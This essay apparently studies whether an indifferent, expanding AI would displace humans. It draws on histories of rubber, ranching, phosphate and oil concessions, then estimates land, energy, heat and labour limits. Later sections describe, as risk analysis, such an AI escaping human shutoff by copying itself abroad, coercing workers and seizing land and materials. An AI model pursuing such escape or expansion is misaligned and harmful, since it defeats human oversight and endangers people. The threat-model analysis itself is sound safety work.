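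The House of Commons then set up a committee to find out whether the British directors were responsible. According to *The Red Rubber Report*, a newspaper summary from July 1913, the committee found that the atrocities were real and that Arana had known about them and was responsible. It also found that the directors had been culpably negligent, and that one of them did not know the language in which the board often held its meetings. But British law could punish them for slave trading in another country only if they had taken an active part in it, and the committee found no evidence that they had. The company was dissolved in 1913, according to Farje's *The Putumayo Atrocities*.

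By then the abuse had lasted at least ten years, because one former employee swore that he had seen a massacre at the company's main station in 1903. The often-repeated figure of 30,000 deaths between 1900 and 1912 comes from Casement. Taussig warns that nobody could have taken a census there, that estimates of the original Huitoto population range from about 50,000 to 250,000, and that it is very hard to tell how many people were killed and how many died of disease or fled. Farje puts the dead at 100,000 or more, apparently including people in other parts of the rubber region. Casement had no doubt that violence and hardship had killed far more people than imported disease.

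The scandal ruined the company but did not free its workers. Arana's business continued in the Putumayo, and when Indigenous workers rose up in 1917, Peru sent troops to suppress the uprising. Between 1924 and 1930, a manager who had kept his job through the scandal worked with his brother to move more than 6,700 people deeper into Peru. By the brother's account, about half of them then died of measles.

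### Restraint by someone stronger

In all these cases, the companies gave way only to those whose actions they could not prevent. Mexico could send police into the oil fields, Britain could keep Iranian oil off the market, and Belgium could take over a colony from its own king. Morel and Hardenburg had no such power, and they got results only by persuading governments that did. Those governments usually had other reasons to act as well, such as revenue, merchants who had been shut out, or British subjects among the victims. The Huitoto were not strong enough to stop Arana, and for many years no powerful government wanted to stop him.

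This makes it harder to learn from the history how a merely indifferent company behaves. If a company stays on its own site because a government would punish it for going further, we can't tell what it would have done otherwise. The Putumayo gives some idea, but Arana needed forced labor, so it doesn't show how a company that needed nothing from people would have behaved. The oil companies in Equatorial Guinea are a closer example. They had little to fear from Obiang's government and still left most of Malabo's residents where they were, but the oil was offshore.

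## What happened when companies wanted the land people lived on?

Offshore oil is an easy test of the leave-alone scenario, and a company that wants the land people live on but has little use for the people is a harder one.

### Sheep in Tierra del Fuego

Tierra del Fuego lies at the southern tip of South America. Its main island, which Chile and Argentina divided in 1881, covers about 48,000 km², slightly more than Denmark. Most of the interior belonged to the Selk'nam, also called the Ona, who lived mainly by hunting the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama. Each family group had hunting rights in its own territory, so a group that lost its land had to enter another group's.

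Gold miners arrived in 1881 and sheep ranchers a few years later. In 1890 Chile leased about a million hectares to the businessman José Nogueira. By 1894 the government had granted 1.5 million hectares for sheep, more than half of Chile's share of the territory (Riesco 2021, *Lecciones y proyecciones del "Sumario sobre vejámenes inferidos a indígenas"*). That area is about thirty times the size of Firestone's plantation in Liberia. Because grass is spread across the land, a sheep company, unlike D'Arcy's company in Persia, had a use for almost every hectare that could feed sheep.

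The damage began with fences, which kept out guanacos and cururos, a burrowing rodent that the Selk'nam also ate, and stopped hunters from following the animals that were left. The Selk'nam began to hunt sheep, which they called white guanacos. The conflict became much worse after the Sociedad Explotadora de Tierra del Fuego, the largest ranching company, moved in and fenced off a huge area in 1893. Selk'nam cut the wires, let flocks escape, broke sheep's legs and sometimes killed ranch workers, and the ranchers hunted the Selk'nam with rifles.

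People on the mainland heard that ranchers were paying a bounty for a severed head or a pair of ears. Patagonia Bookshelf's *Judicial enquiry into persecution of the natives of Tierra del Fuego* mentions a ranch worker who boasted of killing "hundreds" of men, women and children. Investigators never proved that the bounty existed and established only one killing.

That killing took place in July 1895. Alexander Cameron, a manager for the Sociedad Explotadora, and four ranch hands tracked a group of Selk'nam who had cut fences, and opened fire on them. By the third day one Selk'nam was dead and the rest had surrendered, 164 people in all. Under an agreement made that May, the company was supposed to send captives to a Catholic mission on nearby Dawson Island. This time the governor, Manuel Señoret, ordered them sent to Punta Arenas, the main town in the region, where a committee of officials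 and foreign consuls gave the children away to local families. Camila José de Paz, who had gone there to get a child for herself, testified that parents hid their children by using them as pillows. She complained that the committee gave children only to its favorites.

A Santiago newspaper published letters about these events in November, and a judge opened an investigation. He took more than 150 statements, but none from a Selk'nam, although the missionaries had offered interpreters. Moritz Braun, who had ordered the capture, paid the bail for Cameron and his men. In 1904 the judge acquitted all five. He accepted their claim of self-defense and noted that Chile's parliament had never defined the legal status of Indigenous people.

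The companies did most of the fencing, shooting and capturing, while the Chilean state gave them the land without considering who lived there. The region had no judge until 1892. According to Riesco, the government left its policy toward Indigenous people to private companies, missionaries and an unsupervised governor.

### Missions and disease

The missionaries on Dawson Island belonged to the Salesians, a Catholic order that wanted to save the Selk'nam from the ranchers. In *Centenario del cierre de la Misión de Dawson* (2011), the historian Mateo Martinic reports that about 1,000 people entered the mission in just over twenty years, four fifths of them Selk'nam. He reproduces a list of 862 deaths between 1889 and 1911. More than half of those deaths occurred from 1896 to 1899, when the ranchers were sending the most captives. When the mission closed in September 1911, the last 25 residents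 left with the missionaries.

Tuberculosis was the most common recorded cause of death, and measles and influenza also caused epidemics. The missionaries housed people close together, changed their food and clothing, and kept them from moving around as they used to. Martinic admires the missionaries but thinks they made a serious mistake by choosing an island outside Selk'nam territory, because this meant removing perhaps half of the Selk'nam from their land. Death rates seem to have been lower at a second mission, on the Argentine side of the main island, where people could come and go.

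Estimates of the original Selk'nam population differ widely. The anthropologist Martin Gusinde estimated 3,500 to 4,000. Garcia-Moro (1992), in *Reconstrucción del proceso de extinción de los Selknam*, points out that he based this on how much of the island was suitable for hunting, which makes it an upper limit. She worked backward from mission records. About 783 Selk'nam were alive in 1899, and only about 321 of them had been born before 1880, judging by the ages of people baptized on Dawson. Even allowing for earlier killings, deportations and natural deaths, she doubts that the original population was above 1,500.

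In 1919 Gusinde found 279 Selk'nam. That was a fall of about 80% in roughly forty years if Garcia-Moro's estimate of the earlier population is right, and of more than 90% if Gusinde's is.

Garcia-Moro cites an estimate by Martinic that ranchers and others killed about 200 Selk'nam and deported 800. She concludes that disease and the collapse of their way of life killed far more than the massacres did. Casali, Fugassa and Guichón add that the population's steep decline began before the Argentine mission opened, so the missions can't account for all of it.

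But ranching contributed to the deaths from disease. Garcia-Moro argues that Selk'nam bands were too small and scattered to keep infections like these going outside the missions, and hunger made people more vulnerable to tuberculosis. Ranchers had taken the hunting grounds and sent many survivors to a place where hundreds of people lived together. Most of the people who died there had never been shot at by anyone who wanted them dead, but they would probably have lived longer if nobody had wanted their land for grazing.

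Some Selk'nam families survived. Their descendants want the genocide recognized, but Contested Histories' *Commemorating the Selk'nam Genocide* reports that many object to being called extinct.

### Phosphate on Banaba

Banaba, or Ocean Island, is a raised coral island of about 6 km² in the central Pacific. About 450 people lived there in 1900, when a prospector for a Sydney company traced a rock doorstop to the island. The rock was high-grade phosphate, a valuable fertilizer. Edwards recounts in *Phosphate mining and the relocation of the Banabans to northern Fiji* that the company soon had mining rights for 999 years at £50 a year, and that Britain annexed the island in 1901.

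Phosphate is a point resource, but on an island this small it lay under much of the land where people lived. Miners dug it out and left a field of coral pinnacles where nothing useful would grow. They had little need for the Banabans' labor because they brought in workers from other Pacific islands, Japan and China, who came to outnumber the Banabans.

British officials expected mining to make Banaba uninhabitable and tried for about 25 years to persuade the Banabans to leave, but the Banabans refused. By 1940 they had reluctantly accepted that they would need another home, and they asked for Wakaya, an empty island in Fiji. A survey found that it had too little farmland and water. In 1942 the officials bought another Fijian island, Rabi, which was on sale for £25,000. They paid for it with the Banabans' phosphate royalties, though no Banaban representative had visited it.

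Japan invaded Banaba the same year. About a third of the Banabans died during the three-year occupation, and the Japanese sent most of the rest to camps on other islands. After the war, British officials gathered the survivors and falsely told them that they could not go home because of war damage. The British Phosphate Commissioners, who ran the mine for the British, Australian and New Zealand governments, wanted to resume mining.

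On December 15, 1945, one of the commissioners' ships landed 1,003 people on Rabi, about 3,200 km from Banaba. Of these, 703 were Banabans, nearly half of them children, and the rest were Gilbertese relatives and friends. They found tents and enough food for two months. Officials promised they could go back after two years if they wanted.

When 149 landowners visited Banaba in 1946 to register their boundaries, no houses were standing. Makin Corrie, a Banaban elder, told Edwards that they realized then that the phosphate commissioners, not the Japanese, had destroyed the villages. Mining resumed in 1947. In a secret ballot that year, the Banabans, who no longer had homes on Banaba, chose to stay on Rabi.

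The Banabans later sued in the British courts. After 221 days of hearings, the judge found in 1976 that the British government had failed them morally but owed them nothing in law. The three governments then offered 10 million Australian dollars if the Banabans dropped all further legal action. The Banabans accepted in 1981 and received interest for the delay, but they could spend only the income from the money.

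Nauru, the nearest island to Banaba, shows that mining did not have to end with people being removed. Phosphate companies wrecked about 80% of Nauru, but its people stayed and later won independence and control of the phosphate. Staying may have been easier there because Nauru is larger than Banaba, which also suffers from long droughts. The war mattered too, because the Japanese army forced the Banabans out after British officials had been unwilling to do so for a quarter of a century.

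British officials had some concern for the Banabans, and they wrote a resettlement plan and found them somewhere to live. But this was possible only because another habitable island, Rabi, was for sale and had almost nobody on it except a few plantation workers. Edwards warns that people who have to leave islands because of climate change are unlikely to find a similar place. If the phosphate commissioners had needed every island in the Pacific, even well-meaning officials could not have moved the Banabans to safety.

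### Oil in southern Sudan

Oil development in Sudan led to the removal of far more people than sheep farming did in Tierra del Fuego or phosphate mining did on Banaba, even though an oil company doesn't need to dig up a whole district to get at the oil.

In Ferguson's example from Sudan, paramilitaries drove people out before the "uninhabited" land was offered to companies. In Block 5A, a concession in what is now South Sudan, exploration came before the displacement. A group of companies led by the Swedish firm Lundin signed a contract for the area during a long civil war. According to Global Policy Forum (2010), the government did not fully control it at the time.

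According to Human Rights Watch, Lundin evacuated about a hundred workers and stopped operations for eighteen months. It resumed late in 2000, after the government and its militia had burned out and displaced many thousands of the Nuer people who lived there. In March 2001 the company announced a significant oil find. It stopped again in January 2002, after one of its helicopters was shot down. The government launched another major operation along the oil road, mainly against civilians.

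In 2010 the Dutch peace organization PAX reported on these events for a coalition of aid agencies that had worked in Sudan. It concluded that the start of exploration set off escalating violence as the government and its allies tried to secure the oil fields. Thousands of people died and almost 200,000 had to flee. In 2021 Swedish prosecutors charged Lundin's chief executive and chairman with aiding and abetting war crimes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lundin Petroleum lawsuit re complicity war crimes Sudan*. Both men denied the charges.

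It is hard to say how many of these people would have had to flee anyway, because the war had begun long before Lundin arrived. But the wells and roads can't have taken up the land of 200,000 people. The government wanted the area secure, and it treated the people there as a threat. If local people might shoot at a rig, driving everyone away may cost less than guarding the rig for twenty years, even if there is no oil under their homes. So people who live near a point resource may be safe only as long as nobody thinks they could interfere with extracting it.

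### Why ranchers killed hunters

The destruction of the Selk'nam followed a pattern that historians have found on other continents. In *‘We are Determined to Exterminate Them’*, the introduction to a collection of case studies, Adhikari (2014) asks why hunter-gatherers so often perished when commercial stock farmers, who raised sheep or cattle for distant markets, entered their land. In northern California, the Yuki fell from perhaps 12,000 people to no more than 300 within about ten years of the settlers' invasion. Tasmania and Victoria each lost more than 80% of their Aboriginal population within fifteen years of the start of large-scale ranching.

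Part of Adhikari's answer is that commercial ranching spread quickly. Crop farmers tended to expand one field at a time. Herders who kept animals mainly for their own use had limited need for more land, and they often found ways to live alongside hunters. But a rancher who sold wool or meat to an industrial country could nearly always profit from more pasture. Distance was little obstacle because cattle can walk to market. In the early 1860s, the ranching frontier in Queensland, Australia, advanced by up to 300 km in a year.

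The animals then drank or fouled the water and trampled the plants that the hunters lived on, while settlers shot the game. Hungry people killed livestock, and some attacked the settlers. The settlers were few, scattered, armed and often deep in debt, so they were easily frightened, and they took revenge on whole communities. Colonial governments were usually too far away to stop them, and often didn't want to.

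In many places the settlers also had no economic reason to keep the hunters alive. A ranch needs few workers, and ranchers thought hunters made poor ones. In the 1880s, the Norwegian traveler Carl Lumholtz heard colonists in Queensland complain that Aboriginal people would not work and "hence they are not fit to live".

Adhikari considers racism important here, but mainly because it made killing easier to justify. His best evidence is the Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking people in southern Africa. They turned to commercial ranching in the 1810s and 1820s and then killed San hunter-gatherers about as thoroughly as European settlers did.

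Tierra del Fuego fits this explanation closely. The companies wanted pasture for the wool trade, needed only a few shepherds and hired most of them from abroad. The case is a partly independent test of the explanation. Adhikari already believed that it held for Latin America, but he did not base it on Tierra del Fuego, since his planned chapter on the island was never finished.

### Exceptions to the pattern

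Adhikari says that commercial ranching was generally genocidal toward hunter-gatherers, not that it always was, and several chapters in the same collection describe exceptions.

The clearest case is Ghanzi, a dry region in what is now Botswana. White ranchers settled there in the late nineteenth century and got along fairly peacefully with the San. The ranchers were far from any large market, so they had little reason to fill the land with cattle, and enough open country remained between the farms for people to hunt and gather. The ranchers also needed San workers, spoke San languages and hunted for some of their own food. Adhikari thinks this supports the theory that the profit motive drove the violence, because the violence was missing where that motive was weak.

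Other exceptions make the role of labor less clear. In Western Australia, cattle ranchers depended on Aboriginal workers. The ranchers treated these workers harshly and took their land, but Aboriginal communities survived. The pearling industry there also depended on Aboriginal workers, but it destroyed some groups. United Fruit and the Congo rubber companies differed in a similar way.

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, employers were desperately short of workers after the wars of 1904–1908. The colonial government nevertheless set out to exterminate San communities. It spared the Damara, who were also hunter-gatherers, because officials and academics considered the Damara born servants and the San incorrigible criminals. The San's value as workers did not protect them, because the colonizers wrongly believed they were useless.

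In Indian Territory, on the plains north of Texas, Native Americans rented some of their reservation land to cattlemen, who paid for the land even though they didn't need the owners' labor. Homesteaders then arrived in far larger numbers than the cattlemen, and the United States government broke up the reservations. Adhikari guesses that the cattlemen would eventually have taken everything too.

Peaceful cases like Ghanzi may be more common than the collection suggests, because a peaceful frontier is less likely to attract a historian of genocide. Adhikari began with the near extermination of the San in South Africa's Cape Colony and then looked for similar conflicts elsewhere. The collection also lacks planned chapters on several other regions, including Patagonia and parts of Asia, which were never finished.

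The comparison with an indifferent AI is also imperfect because many settlers feared and despised the people they killed, and wanted revenge for dead cattle or relatives. An AI might have none of these feelings, and would then lack one motive for massacres. But fences can starve hunters whether or not the people who build them feel any hostility. Garcia-Moro found that disease and disruption killed more Selk'nam than massacres did, which suggests that much of the loss could have happened without hatred.

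### The trouble with studying enclaves

These cases also raise a question about premise 3 of the argument from concessions, that companies mostly took the resource and left the people in place. The premise is about all concessions, so checking it requires looking beyond resource enclaves.

An enclave, by definition, has a society around it. If a company or its allies kill or expel the people in that society, scholars usually discuss the case as conquest, genocide or civil war. The Sociedad Explotadora held a concession, as Firestone did, but most of what historians write about its neighbors appears in studies of genocide. A survey of enclaves is therefore a poor way to find out how often people survive, because it will show that they nearly always do.

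A calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that people stayed in a share *p* of all extraction projects. Suppose also that scholars label a project an enclave with probability *a* if people stayed and with probability *b* if they did not. Among the projects that scholars call enclaves, the share in which people stayed is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *b* is zero, this share is 100% whatever *p* is. Even if *b* is a little above zero, the share can be far from the truth. For example, with invented values of 0.8 for *a* and 0.05 for *b*, if people stayed in only 20% of all projects, they would have stayed in 80% of the enclaves in the collection.

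A collection of genocides has the opposite fault, since people were killed or driven out in nearly all of them. Some cases are missing from both kinds of collection. In *Condemned to Disappear*, Gigoux (2022) describes how officials, settlers and even missionaries explained the Selk'nam's falling numbers as an extinction, as if it were a natural event. If historians had accepted that explanation, they would have counted the Selk'nam neither as neighbors whom a company left alone nor as its victims.

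A fairer study would begin with a list drawn up without knowing the outcomes, such as every concession a government granted in a certain period or a random sample of the world's mines. Researchers would then find out who lived at each site beforehand and what became of them. For older concessions this would often be impossible, because nobody counted the people before the company arrived.

The table below covers eleven cases and is no substitute for such a study. The cases were chosen because they are well documented or illustrate a particular point, and several entries are judgment calls. "Need for local labor" means how much the company needed the people who already lived there to work for it.

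| Case | Type of resource | Need for local labor | Outside restraint | Outcome for local people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Arcy's concession, Persia | Point (oil) | Some | Weak at first, stronger later | Nearly all stayed |
| Oil in Equatorial Guinea | Point (oil, offshore) | Low | Weak | Most stayed; some lost homes to compounds |
| Ok Tedi, Papua New Guinea | Point (copper, gold) | Some | State could close the mine but wanted the revenue | Most stayed; many lost fish and gardens |
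| Hudson's Bay Company | Diffuse (furs) | High, until farmers wanted the prairies | Rival traders until 1821 | Forest peoples mostly stayed; prairie peoples lost most of their land |
| United Fruit, Costa Rica | Diffuse (banana land) | High, but few people lived there before | Workers could leave | Workers' families were better off |
| Abir and Anversoise, Congo | Diffuse (wild rubber) | Very high | Almost none for years | Forced labor and mass death |
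| Peruvian Amazon Company | Diffuse (wild rubber) | Very high | Almost none for years | Forced labor and mass death |
| Rudd Concession | Point (gold), then diffuse (farmland) | Low at first | Collapsed within five years | Conquest and loss of land |
| Tierra del Fuego | Diffuse (pasture) | Low | Almost none | Near destruction of the Selk'nam |
| Banaba | Point (phosphate), but under much of the island | Low | Weak; the governments that ran the mine included the colonial ruler | Removal of the whole people |
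| Block 5A, Sudan | Point (oil) | Low | Almost none; the government led the attacks | Thousands dead, almost 200,000 displaced |

In Tierra del Fuego, Banaba and Sudan, someone wanted the land itself or wanted it empty, had little need for the people on it, and met little resistance from anyone stronger. In all three places, people were removed or died. Most people in Malabo were needed just as little and had just as little protection, but nobody wanted their land. The model behind the atoms argument predicts this pattern, but adding just Nauru and Indian Territory to the table would make the pattern less consistent.

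## Which of these limits would bind an expanding AI?

Companies mostly left people in place when they wanted little land, needed local workers or feared a stronger government. An expanding AI might outgrow all of these limits, though probably not at the same time, and some could hold for decades.

### Ten doublings

The 145,738 km² of mining land that Maus mapped is about 0.1% of the world's land. Suppose an AI's mines, factories and solar panels covered the same share and then kept doubling. After *n* doublings they would cover

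0.1% × 2ⁿ

of the land. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten doublings would cover all of it.

The starting figure makes little difference. *Global mining footprint mapped from high-resolution satellite imagery* has the lowest estimate of mining land, about 66,000 km², and starting from there takes eleven doublings. An AI that began with 100 km² would need between 20 and 21. It also matters little that today's mines serve human wants. Gold and coal account for about 44% of mining land by Maus's count. An AI might not want the gold and could replace the coal with solar power, but leaving out both would add less than one doubling.

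The assumption that the footprint keeps doubling is shakier. Miners have lately extracted more while disturbing less new land, so output can grow faster than land use. But a solar panel can collect only the light that falls on it, so an AI that ran on sunlight and wanted much more energy would eventually need much more area.

People looking at a map would get little warning that land was running out. After seven doublings, the machines would cover about 13% of the land, and most people might still live where they always had. Three more doublings would take the rest. Most concession companies never got beyond the equivalent of the first few doublings, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen in the last three.

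Energy use gives a similar answer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. That is an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or 0.04 watts for each square meter of the Earth's surface. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1,360 watts per square meter. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, that comes to a quarter as much, and Earth reflects about 30% of it back into space. The planet therefore absorbs

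1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square meter.

The absorbed sunlight is about 5,900 times the energy people use. Twelve doublings would multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so it would match the absorbed sunlight during the thirteenth doubling.

Solar panels on land would reach their limit earlier. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. He puts current energy use at 18 terawatts, which leaves room for between eight and nine doublings. Building on the sea as well would add fewer than two more.

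### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Today this heat warms the planet far less than greenhouse gases do, but it grows with energy use. Balbi and Lingam calculated how much warming it would cause by itself. If machines release *Q* watts of extra heat per square meter, and the planet's average temperature starts at 288 kelvins (15 °C), it rises by

288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1] degrees.

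The formula uses a fourth root because a warmer planet radiates heat into space much faster, which partly offsets the warming. Although simple, the formula came reasonably close to detailed climate simulations for the United States and western Europe. Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the real warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere.

The table shows how many doublings of today's energy use would cause each of three levels of warming from earlier research if the energy came from fuels or nuclear reactors. It also shows the limits on land and sunlight.

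| What happens | Doublings from today's level |
|---|---|
| Solar panels cover all land | 8–9 |
| Warming of 6 °C, perhaps enough for a worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9 |
| Warming of 12 °C, too hot for people across much of the Earth | 10 |
| A footprint the size of today's mines covers all land | 10 |
| Warming of 42 °C, at which the planet may start to lose its oceans | 12 |
| Energy use equals the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 12–13 |

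More efficient machines wouldn't change this much. Releasing a tenth as much heat for the same work would allow between three and four more doublings. Solar power also causes less heating, because Earth would have absorbed most of that light anyway. Only the light that the ground would have reflected adds heat, and that is at most 30% of the energy the panels collect. But an AI that relied on panels would need the land itself, and less heating would not help people much if they lost their fields.

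### How fast a robot economy could grow

Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable in less than a thousand years. Humanity's energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era. At that rate, it would double ten times in about 350 years, which is long enough for people to change course many times.

An economy run by robots might take much less time. Economic growth is slow today partly because new factories need workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers a robot that can do the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year. It assumes the robot would earn its owner at least five times that salary, and would therefore pay for itself in less than six months. If owners spent the income on more robots, the number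 of robots could double within months.

The paper also raises the possibility of robots that reproduce as fast as fruit flies. Flies show that physics allows this, and engineers, unlike evolution, can accept a loss now to build something that is useful later. But a fruit fly doesn't have to make computer chips, so this comparison is much more speculative than the one with wages.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses firmer data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He models an economy in which robots and computers replace all human workers but no other technology improves. If this economy put all its output into making more of itself, it could double in about a year. Construction delays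 would lengthen that somewhat, but the doubling time would stay well under two years. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months.

Today's economy has few robots, so the first doubling would be slower. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that it would take about five years if 13% of national output went into the automated sector, roughly the share the United States now invests in buildings and equipment. If 0.1% went in, it would take about twelve years.

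If the first doubling took five years and each of the next nine took one, all ten would take 14 years. If each of the next nine took two years, the total would be 23 years. Even at the slower pace, 350 years of ordinary growth would happen in about a generation.

Energy supply could grow even faster. Binder's design in Part 4 uses thin solar panels that last one year instead of 25, because a fleet that doubles every few weeks doesn't need old panels. Counting factories, power lines and transport, he gets a doubling time of ten days to a month. This would take a lot of robot labor and some technology that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Other industries would probably limit the economy's growth before energy did.

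These estimates cover what machines could do and don't address whether anyone would let them. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on an online forum likewise thought the analysis showed that such growth is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is.

### Scarce copper and limited wants

Growth might stall because a material runs out. By the estimates in Part 4, known reserves of iodine and cesium, which go into the panels, would be used up at about 100 terawatts, only two or three doublings from now. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts. Binder thinks machines could extract iodine from seawater and that a different panel design could avoid cesium.

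His figures suggest that copper would run short once panels covered a little more than a quarter of the land, though he writes that it would become a problem only once they covered most of it. Covering all land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, and the world's known resources are about 1,500 million. Machines might replace much of the copper with aluminum. If they couldn't, growth in solar power would stop about two doublings before panels covered all the land.

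Oil would run out much earlier. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. The economy could switch to electricity, but it would then double in about two years instead of one.

Chips are harder to judge. A reader of Part 1 argued that advanced chip production is so complicated and slow to expand that it could become the main obstacle, perhaps at the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by investing early. He added that he had not examined the chip industry in detail.

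Shortages would give people time but wouldn't necessarily protect them, because an AI that runs short of copper has more reason to take the copper in people's power lines and buildings.

Limited demand might also stop growth. Another reader of Part 1 pointed out that today's economy makes things because somebody wants them, and asked who would be "buying a car every other day". This is a good objection to the idea that a human-run economy would double every month to supply consumers. Weak demand probably also limited Firestone's planting.

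A third reader answered by imagining that you have landed on an alien planet and are building ever more automated factories there. You don't need the native creatures as customers. If they live on resources the factories could use, you can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and output grows in every case. The second reader objected that this assumes people have lost control of the machines. It does, and the assumption is correct for an unconstrained AI. An AI with one open-ended goal would build to serve that goal, so human demand would not limit how much it built.

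### What AI still needs people for

AI developers need fewer people for software work than they used to. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the AI company Anthropic thinks AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without human involvement. But these systems still run on machines that people make, power and repair.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss when AI could survive and keep making copies of itself if every human died. Machines would then have to run the power stations and repair whatever broke. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them.

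Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems going. Lee's examples help explain why the number is so high. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone at that mine has to do whatever the machines there can't. Other people climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. In Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, thousands of employees know which settings keep a particular machine from failing, and much of this isn't written down. Lee thinks that if they all disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again.

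Their forecasts are far apart:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | | 10–20% |

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software, which should improve as AI does. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot may need repairs after a few days of work. Lee also points to small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years ago and still aren't widespread.

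Binder agrees with Cotra about hardware. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook. A crude hand can evidently do skilled work if a capable mind controls it. This is a good answer to Lee's point about hands, but it doesn't address batteries, breakdowns and repair bills, which may be Lee's better argument.

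*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates how long the delay might be. In its example, computers take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work after 92. But the example assumes that the world's AI computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years instead of about 80. The example also assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work, so its dates are not a reliable forecast.

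AI's dependence on people will probably shrink gradually, and even partial automation would allow a lot of growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone displaced from the other nineteen could move to that one.

Even if an AI depended completely on human workers, that would protect fewer people than it might seem to. Tens of millions of workers is less than 1% of the world's population. Those workers need farmers, doctors and families, so the AI would need many more people than that, but still possibly far from everyone. Workers can also be held captive even when they are needed, as they were by the Congo rubber companies. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs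 only a few thousand people, since it might then get by with volunteers or people it had coerced. Constant surveillance would also make forced labor cheaper by reducing the cost of guards.

### What governments can still shut off

For now, people can stop an AI by refusing to supply it. An electric company can cut off a data center, a chip maker can refuse an order, and a government can compel either to do so. Binder mentions that in 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, days after its release.

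Vernon's obsolescing bargain applies well to AI hardware but not to the software. A data center is about as hard to move as a copper mine, so once one is built, the state gains power over its owner. But an AI could copy itself to another country in hours, an option the oil companies in Mexico did not have. Those copies would still need chips, and few plants can make good ones, so governments that control the plants have a stronger hold than a government that controls a single data center.

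Whether they would use it is less certain. Papua New Guinea's government kept the Ok Tedi mine open for the money, and Binder expects the same temptation on a much larger scale. If one state bans robot factories, the factories go to a neighboring one. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China soon has far more industry, and therefore far more weapons. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival. A government might also come to rely on AI for its army and power grid, and then it could hardly switch the machines off without disarming itself.

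Binder also thinks automation could weaken ordinary people's influence over their own governments. Rulers have usually needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler funded by oil needs them less, and Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." If other governments came to resemble Equatorial Guinea's, they might still be able to restrain an AI but have less reason to do it for their people's sake.

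These limits would not bind an unconstrained AI, because by definition nobody can cut off its power or refuse it chips. Cárdenas and Morel are not precedents for restraining it, since both depended on a government that the companies could not ignore. The definition doesn't establish how likely such an AI is.

### Air, deserts and orbit

A company can ruin a river, but its managers, shareholders and customers still need air to breathe. BHP's directors didn't fish in the Ok Tedi River, but they would have suffered like everyone else if the mine had poisoned the whole atmosphere. No concession company ever operated on a scale where this mattered, so history offers little evidence of how an owner would act if it could survive the loss of the biosphere.

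An AI needs no food, and its machines might last longer without oxygen and moisture, which corrode metal. Heat would be something of a problem, because hot computers are harder to cool. But an AI could tolerate a lot of environmental damage that would kill people, and causing some of that damage would help it grow faster. Binder's tables suggest that a robot economy running at full speed on fossil fuels could double in about seven months, compared with about 17 months on solar panels. He expects people to give up the faster option because of the climate. An AI that didn't care about the climate could burn the fuel first and switch to solar panels when the fuel ran out.

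The same toughness also gives an AI more places to expand, which is the best argument that it would leave people alone. A rubber company needed the wet, fertile land that farmers wanted, but solar panels work very well in deserts where almost nobody lives, and machines there wouldn't need a river or a town. An AI that built there could grow for a while without displacing anyone.

How long this lasted would depend on how fast the AI grew. Suppose its machines could work entirely on the driest and coldest quarter of the land. If they started on 0.1% of all land, they would fill that quarter after about eight doublings. They would need the rest of the land two doublings later, which would take two to four years at the growth rates Binder calculates. By then, no nearly empty island like Rabi would be left for the people they displaced.

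The Sun gives off enough energy for about 44 doublings of humanity's current energy use, while the sunlight reaching Earth allows only twelve or thirteen. An AI that moved its growth into space could keep expanding for a long time without taking any fields. But if it can use Earth and space together, the extra room in space doesn't give it a reason to leave the fields alone.

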